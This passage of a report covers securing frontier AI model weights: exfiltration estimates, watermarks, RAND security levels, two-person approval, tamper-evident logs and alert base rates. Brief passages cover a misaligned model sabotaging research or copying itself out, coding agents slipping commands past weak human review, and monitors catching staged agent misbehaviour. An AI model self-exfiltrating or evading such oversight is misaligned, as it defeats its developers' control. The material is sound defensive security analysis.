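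These figures are sensitive to guesses, especially about the chance of detection, which the researchers call highly situational. They also assume that this chance stays constant however much the attacker takes each day, and they leave out the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's machines, which someone might notice. They exclude physical access, so the model doesn't cover an insider who can carry out a disk. It applies best to a remote intruder, or to an employee who can reach an inference server only over the network.

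A company can limit traffic inside its own network. Voice output raises the daily data per user about a thousandfold, but if separate machines turn the model's text into speech, the server with the weights needs to send out only text. The company can then set a much lower limit on that server's outgoing data.

### Defences in the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues also tested three changes to the weights. One was extra training to make them harder to compress. It made compression 3 to 10 per cent less effective, which would lengthen a 32-hour transfer to about 35 hours at most.

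Another was a moving target defence, in which the server periodically rearranges the model's weights without changing its behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers then showed that an attacker can largely undo this by converting each piece to a standard form. They recovered a useful layer with little computing, although rebuilding a whole model seemed much harder. The defence may therefore delay a thief, but it isn't reliable.

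The researchers preferred the forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. Computing the mark took a tenth of a second on one GPU, and they could still read all of it after further training on 1.2 million tokens. They tested only one layer and did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Heavy compression would probably be a harsher test than further training because it changes nearly every weight.

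If each storage area held a differently watermarked copy of the model, the company could tell which area a leaked copy came from and check who had been able to read that area. Watermarks do not close any of the access paths an attacker could use, and they do not help if the thief keeps the stolen model private.

### Security Level 3 and its timetable

A developer has to combine these controls into a programme. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) catalogues 262 controls, adapted from NIST's SP 800-53, for the third of the five levels in RAND's 2024 framework. That level is meant to stop organised cybercrime and insiders. The catalogue addresses 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible.

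Several controls in SP 800-53 bear directly on movement:

- **AC-4** governs where information may flow within and between systems.
- **SC-7** requires monitored and controlled connections at the system's outer boundary and at important points inside it. An enhancement, SC-7(10), deals with preventing and testing for data theft.
- **SC-32** divides a system into separate physical or logical domains.
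- **CM-7(5)** permits only approved software to run.
- **IA-3** makes devices prove their identity before they connect.

NIST leaves blanks in many of these controls for the organisation to fill in. SC-32, for instance, lets the organisation choose which components to separate, so a developer could adopt it and still put its training jobs and checkpoint storage in one domain. The number of controls a company has adopted is a poor measure of how many paths between systems it has removed.

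RAND designed the catalogue to be implemented gradually within six to 12 months, or about five to ten controls a week, though many developers will already have some of them. RAND's announcement cites no company that has met this timetable. Some controls mainly require changing settings, while giving every job its own identity may mean changing hundreds of programs. At a company that starts with shared credentials throughout, the movement controls will probably take longer than the average control.

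*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, December 2026) relays a Financial Times report that both companies were at or just below level 3. The report relies on two unnamed people and doesn't assess individual controls, so it can't show whether either company has limited lateral movement well. It also doesn't include how long they took to reach that level. If the report is accurate, even companies with very large security budgets had not clearly passed the level that RAND's catalogue describes.

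The Institute for Progress recommends that US agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and build a prototype in a government facility, which could settle the question of timing. NIST has released an initial public draft of its own guidance on AI data centre security, SP 800-239, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

### The draft for Security Level 5

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart and colleagues, 2026) addresses the highest of RAND's security levels. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI companies. The web edition lists 43 controls, far fewer than RAND's 262, because this version covers only measures that a company must plan years ahead. A complete version would add these controls to existing government requirements for high-security systems.

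| | RAND's level 3 catalogue | Level 5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Organised cybercrime and insiders | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |
| Controls | 262 | 43 with long lead times, on top of existing requirements |
| Timetable | Six to 12 months | Preparation by 2028 or 2029, then six months to activate |
| Status | Published August 2026, no reported trial | Version 0.1, March 2026, updated in June |

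The draft's isolation rules remove whole groups of edges at once. The network it specifies has no connection to any outside network, and weight enclaves are further isolated within that network. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Where the wider network links separate sites, traffic passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

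Such isolation would change how a company trains its models. Developers that split a training run across several sites constantly exchange large amounts of data between them. Under the draft, any data above the enclave's bandwidth limit would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites might synchronise this way once a day, but acknowledge that the rule may make distributed training infeasible. They have not yet settled the bandwidth limit, which would be the most important control if everything else failed.

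The network has no publicly accessible components, so a company could not serve a protected model to ordinary customers from inside it. The draft is mainly for developers that use their best models to automate their own research. It treats a misaligned model, which might sabotage research or copy itself out of the network, as a distinct kind of insider threat. Many of the same barriers would restrict such a model, but this version has no measures specific to it.

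RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) shows what serving at level 5 might involve. The proposed centres use strict partitions and data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. Because a diode physically removes the return path, an attacker can't restore it with stolen credentials. RAND says that developers could build such centres today with proven technology, but that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

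## Controls on access that staff legitimately hold

Network segmentation does not stop an engineer from copying a checkpoint that her job requires her to open. A company can still limit how many people have such access, set conditions on its use and monitor what they do with it. These controls take staff time and somewhat reduce privacy, and people inside AI companies disagree about how much of either to give up.

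### Fewer people, for less time

If each authorised person has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of being willing to steal the weights, the chance that at least one is willing in a given year is about 33 per cent with 400 authorised people and about 4 per cent with 40. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that each person decides independently. A foreign intelligence service that chooses whom to bribe needs only one person in either case, though a shorter list gives it fewer people to approach.

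Temporary access reduces exposure by limiting how long staff hold a permission. An engineer who needs the weights for two four-hour sessions a month would hold the permission for 8 hours instead of 720. This greatly reduces the risk from a stolen account or a forgotten permission. It helps much less against the engineer herself, who can steal the weights during a session, but she has to request access first, and the request leaves a record.

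In July 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier model security* described a design in which nobody has persistent access to critical production systems. Staff who need access must ask a coworker for it, give a business reason, and receive it only for a limited time. The company wrote that large technology firms already worked this way and that even small AI labs could. Three years later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had recently reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. This suggests that some standing access remained and that the 2023 design was not yet fully in place.

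### A second person's approval

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company controls employees' access to weights:

1. The employee authenticates with a physical security key.
2. She gives a reason for needing access.
3. A second person authorises the request when she makes it.
4. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

A dishonest employee or a thief with one stolen account now needs an accomplice or a story that convinces a second person. How much this helps depends on how often the second person refuses an improper request, and nobody has published that figure. A February 2026 risk report from Anthropic describes a discouraging parallel with its internal coding agents. Employees usually have to approve unfamiliar commands before an agent runs them, but this review appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a command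 look relevant. The company said people stopped being careful because nearly all the commands were harmless.

Requests from trusted colleagues could have the same effect. Approval works better when requests are rare, and when the approver understands the work and doesn't report to the person asking.

Approval to read the weights should be separate from approval to export them. Otherwise an engineer who gives one plausible reason for access, such as debugging an inference server, can also export the weights until her access expires. The February report lists several limits that apply even after a genuine login. Only approved company devices can authenticate to systems containing weights, privileged cloud accounts must authenticate again every hour, and the cloud provider's policy controls prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter.

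An engineer could easily avoid two-person approval by changing a job that reads the weights, if no one else had to review the change. Anthropic's 2024 plans, still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), therefore paired approval with mandatory review of production code. By May 2025, the company required extra reviews for some changes and cryptographically signed commits, and used its model Claude to help review routine changes. It also said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, which an insider who knows of them can use without deceiving an approver.

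### Using a model without copying it

Most researchers need a model's answers, or a version trained further on their data, but not the file containing its weights. A company can give them an interface that accepts a prompt or training request, runs it on a machine they cannot log in to, and returns the result. Anthropic's 2024 plans included research tools of this kind, without direct access to weights. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report separately how many people can query a model, how many can fine-tune it, and how many can read its weights, which would show how far such tools have replaced direct access.

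Interfaces suit interpretability researchers least. A tool can return selected internal values, but each new kind of experiment may need a new feature, and an insider can use the tool to copy the model if it returns enough internal values.

People can misuse a model through an interface even when the interface protects the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of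 it, and nobody took weights.

### Logs, and people who leave

Access logs are useful against an insider only if he can't edit them. A platform administrator may control the machines that record his actions, so the company should send each log entry immediately to a separate system with different administrators.

A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. Each entry contains a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry, so if someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the company has to keep a copy of the latest one where that administrator cannot change it. The chain protects only entries that reach the log, so a machine that stops sending them should trigger an alert.

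In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for working out in advance which records would reveal each kind of attack. They list insider access to stored model files as one route to model theft. They write about applications already in use, but the same exercise works for a research cluster. For a stolen checkpoint, the relevant records would include storage reads, changes to jobs that can read the storage, approvals and outbound transfers. The exercise would also show where records are missing, such as for direct transfers between GPUs.

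Disabling a departing employee's account at the identity provider blocks new logins, but the person may still know fixed API keys, have open sessions, or own jobs that continue to run. The company has to end the sessions, replace the keys and give the jobs a new owner. It has to do the same for people who change teams, such as the Beijing engineer whose old login still worked. xAI alleges that Xuechen Li copied its files three days before resigning, in which case removing his access promptly when he left would have been too late. Temporary access helps here because the employee has less to copy in the final week and the company has less access to remove.

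### What monitoring can see

Suppose an engineer who has never used the model registry downloads a complete model, and within an hour her machine sends 700 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address. The registry log records her identity, the model version and the download size, and the network monitor records the machine, the destination and the amount of data sent. Software can match the two records by machine and time, even if encryption hides what she sent.

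Each event alone has many innocent explanations, so security teams combine records. By January 2024, OpenAI was advertising for an investigator to find insider threats by "correlating data from various sources", according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*. The job included discreet investigations with the legal and personnel departments.

Developers can also set traps, such as the fake model weights mentioned in Anthropic's 2024 plans. Nobody's work requires opening these files, so almost any access to them deserves attention. However, an insider may know about the traps and other protections. Anthropic (2026) removes details from its public safety roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections, but shares the full version with all full-time employees. This helps staff hold the company to its promises, but it also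 gives the details to any employee who intends to steal.

Monitoring sees very little of know-how, which staff can carry away in their heads.

### Twenty innocent people for each thief

Even a very accurate monitor is usually wrong when it raises an alert, because thieves are rare. Take a company with 2,000 staff, one of whom is a thief. Each month its monitor flags the thief with 99 per cent probability and each innocent person with 1 per cent probability. It can expect to flag 0.99 thieves and 0.01 × 1,999, or about 20, innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is the thief is:

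P(thief | alert) = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 19.99) ≈ 4.7%

If a thief is present in only one month out of ten, on average about 0.5 per cent of alerts are right.

The monitor produces about 240 false alerts a year. If these were spread randomly across staff, about 230 innocent people would be flagged at least once. More likely, the monitor would keep flagging the same people, because administrators whose job is to move models always look unusual. Investigators may then learn to ignore alerts about the people with the most access.

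An alert is still useful because it raises the probability that the flagged person is an attacker from 0.05 per cent to nearly 5 per cent. At four hours each, 20 alerts a month would take one investigator about two weeks. Alerts do harm when managers treat them as accusations, but the workload is manageable if the first step is a quiet check of records, such as whether the download matched an approved task.

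The company can also improve the odds. The table uses an assumed detection rate of 99 per cent and false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for every signal.

| What triggers an alert | Innocent people flagged a month | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| One signal, all 2,000 staff | 20 | 5% |
| Unusual download and unusual transfer, if innocent causes are unrelated | 0.2 | 83% |
| The same two signals, if a quarter of innocent people who trigger one also trigger the other | 5 | 16% |
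| One signal, only the 40 people who can read weights, with the thief among them | 0.4 | 72% |

The second row is too optimistic because staff who download models often have to send them somewhere. The last row is the most useful target for a company. Authorising fewer people reduces the number who could steal and makes the monitor's alerts more believable. Similarly, Anthropic says in its 2025 report that two-party control makes access to weights easier to monitor.

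The 99 per cent detection rate is the weakest assumption. No developer has published such a figure for its staff, and a patient thief would try to look normal. The nearest public evidence concerns AI agents. According to the February 2026 report, an AI monitor caught 91 to 100 per cent of staged misbehaviour by coding agents, in tests of 5 to 187 examples. In ordinary use, it raised about 10,000 flags a week. Software removed the common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Nothing reviewed would have contributed significantly to the dangers the company was looking for.

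Such tests are harder to run with people, since a company can't stage thousands of thefts by its own employees. Human reviewers also make mistakes after a correct alert. In its August 2026 account, Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed alerts about flawed training environments as false alarms.

### What developers say they cover

Anthropic's 2025 report describes its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 belongs to a different scale from RAND's Security Level 3. It is meant to protect against "basic" insiders, but not "sophisticated" or state-compromised ones.

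The standard distinguishes basic from sophisticated insiders mainly by their access to systems that process weights, rather than by their skill. A basic insider has neither persistent nor temporary access, while a sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request temporary access. A careless administrator of an inference server therefore counts as sophisticated, and a brilliant engineer who cannot request access counts as basic unless a state has compromised him. The standard's promised protection covers most of the staff but not those closest to the weights, although the approval rules apply to them too.

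Before 14 May 2025, the exclusion in Anthropic's policy was narrower and explicitly named only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company called the change a minor revision and activated ASL-3 the same month. The effect of the change depends on how many people can request access. If 50 of 2,000 staff can, the standard still covers 97.5 per cent of staff, but if every engineer can, it may leave out most of the technical staff.

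Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is also unclear about whether its exclusion for insiders covers outsiders with similar access, such as staff at Amazon and Google, whose clouds Anthropic uses. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post critical of the company, argues that "insiders" was never meant to include them. On that reading, Anthropic would need some other reason to exclude cloud staff. Anthropic does require partners that host its models to have their own insider protections and access approval.

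In February 2026, Anthropic kept sophisticated insiders out of scope and said that defending against them would take more investment than it had yet made. Its later commitments mostly expand monitoring. According to Blockchain News, the company's roadmap includes keeping comprehensive records of critical AI development and using AI to analyse them for insider threats. In August, Anthropic said it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of AI agents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that month's report published by ai.rud.is, notes that the monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

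OpenAI states a broader aim than Anthropic, in less detail. Delaney and colleagues quote a requirement in its Preparedness Framework that safeguards withstand malicious actors "either internal or external", and the company told reporters in 2026 that its security programme defends against insiders, criminals and states. OpenAI doesn't specify in either statement which insiders it expects to stop. Anthropic's promise is easier to check because it is narrower and comes with a definition, so the gap Anthropic admits doesn't show that it protects its weights less well than OpenAI does.

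There is less to report about Google DeepMind than about the other developers. Delaney and colleagues list it among the developers whose safety frameworks reflect both insider threats and misbehaving models. But the passage they cite, from its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, is about models that might undermine human control and contains no commitment about employees.

Better comparisons would need figures that companies have reason to keep private. Delaney and colleagues propose a confidential annex for regulators, listing the number of people at each access level, the results of insider tests and the number of people flagged. They acknowledge that their proposals on insider threats go beyond current practice, and warn that publishing the details could help a malicious employee.

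### Security against speed

Some OpenAI staff were raising security concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to five unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. They took these concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. Their complaints extended beyond the shared code repository to research documentation, much of which OpenAI had kept on GitHub and Slack, and to internal tools that researchers often modified. Three of the sources said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of those tools.

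Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo in 2023 titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members. He later said his warnings were the real reason he was fired. Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024) reported that OpenAI denied this and said it had valued the concerns he raised.

OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, has restricted sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly. In August 2026, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reports that in November the company announced another internal "security sprint" and more than quadrupled its rewards for outsiders who find critical flaws. Those rewards should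 help against intruders, but they do little to stop an employee who carries out an attack using only the access they were granted.

By 2024 OpenAI had approval rules for weights and was recruiting an insider-risk investigator, so the claim that it did nothing for years is too strong. The narrower complaint about broad access to code and documents is more convincing. OpenAI disputes how sensitive the shared material was, but it does not dispute that many projects shared a repository.

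Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. Security work does take people away from products. In its 2026 hardening effort, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Its researchers also rotated off model training. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

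The ongoing burden of access controls depends on what the company restricts. If 40 people each make two requests a week for access to weights, and each request takes 15 minutes of staff time, the company loses 20 hours a week, or half a full-time job. The effect of restricting documents is harder to measure. A researcher who can't search other teams' notes may repeat an experiment that has already failed. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a fairly open research culture partly because they think it attracts staff and leads to breakthroughs.

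The concern about speed is therefore a weak objection to two-person approval for weights, but a much stronger one to dividing know-how into compartments. The former staff mostly complained about know-how, which is the most exposed and which would slow work the most to protect.

### Privacy and suspicion

Monitoring that reads messages and documents to detect theft may also expose an employee's illness, job search or complaint about a manager. It may discourage staff from reporting safety problems, especially if the same team looks for leaks. Employees expect logs on sensitive systems, so recording downloads from a registry is reasonable, but that expectation doesn't justify reading everyone's private messages.

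A company can monitor access to model weights more closely than it monitors individual employees. It can log every read of the weights, hide employees' names from the first reviewer, and require a second person's approval before anyone opens an employee's messages. Staff also need a way to report problems outside the security team. In 2026, Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting breaches of its safety policy, under a policy that also prohibits retaliation.

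Privacy rules can leave gaps in monitoring. In February 2026, Anthropic's monitor of coding agents covered more than 90 per cent of employees. A small minority had opted out, some because they worked with user data that the monitor couldn't yet protect adequately. An insider might well want that data, so the company would need another control there, such as stricter limits on what those employees' agents can reach.

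Insider programmes can also make foreign-born staff into suspects. Extra scrutiny by birthplace would wrong almost everyone subjected to it, although the conviction of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, and the pending charges against a Saudi engineer could make it seem reasonable. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 staff were born abroad and, purely for the sake of argument, each was three times as likely as a colleague born in the country to be the one thief. Each would still have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of being the thief, and there would be a 44 per cent chance that the thief was among the other 1,400, so the extra scrutiny would miss nearly half the thefts.

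A specific approach to an employee is much better evidence of risk than the employee's nationality. The Indian Express reports that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit the OpenAI engineer for an AI venture. A company can ask all staff, wherever they were born, to report such offers. Defenders of closer vetting can reply that foreign governments put pressure on people with relatives or business in their home countries, and that ignoring this leaves those employees exposed. Delaney and colleagues suggest training employees to recognise coercion and giving them a confidential channel to report suspected targeting. An employee whose family is under threat is more likely to use that channel if the company hasn't already treated her as a suspect.
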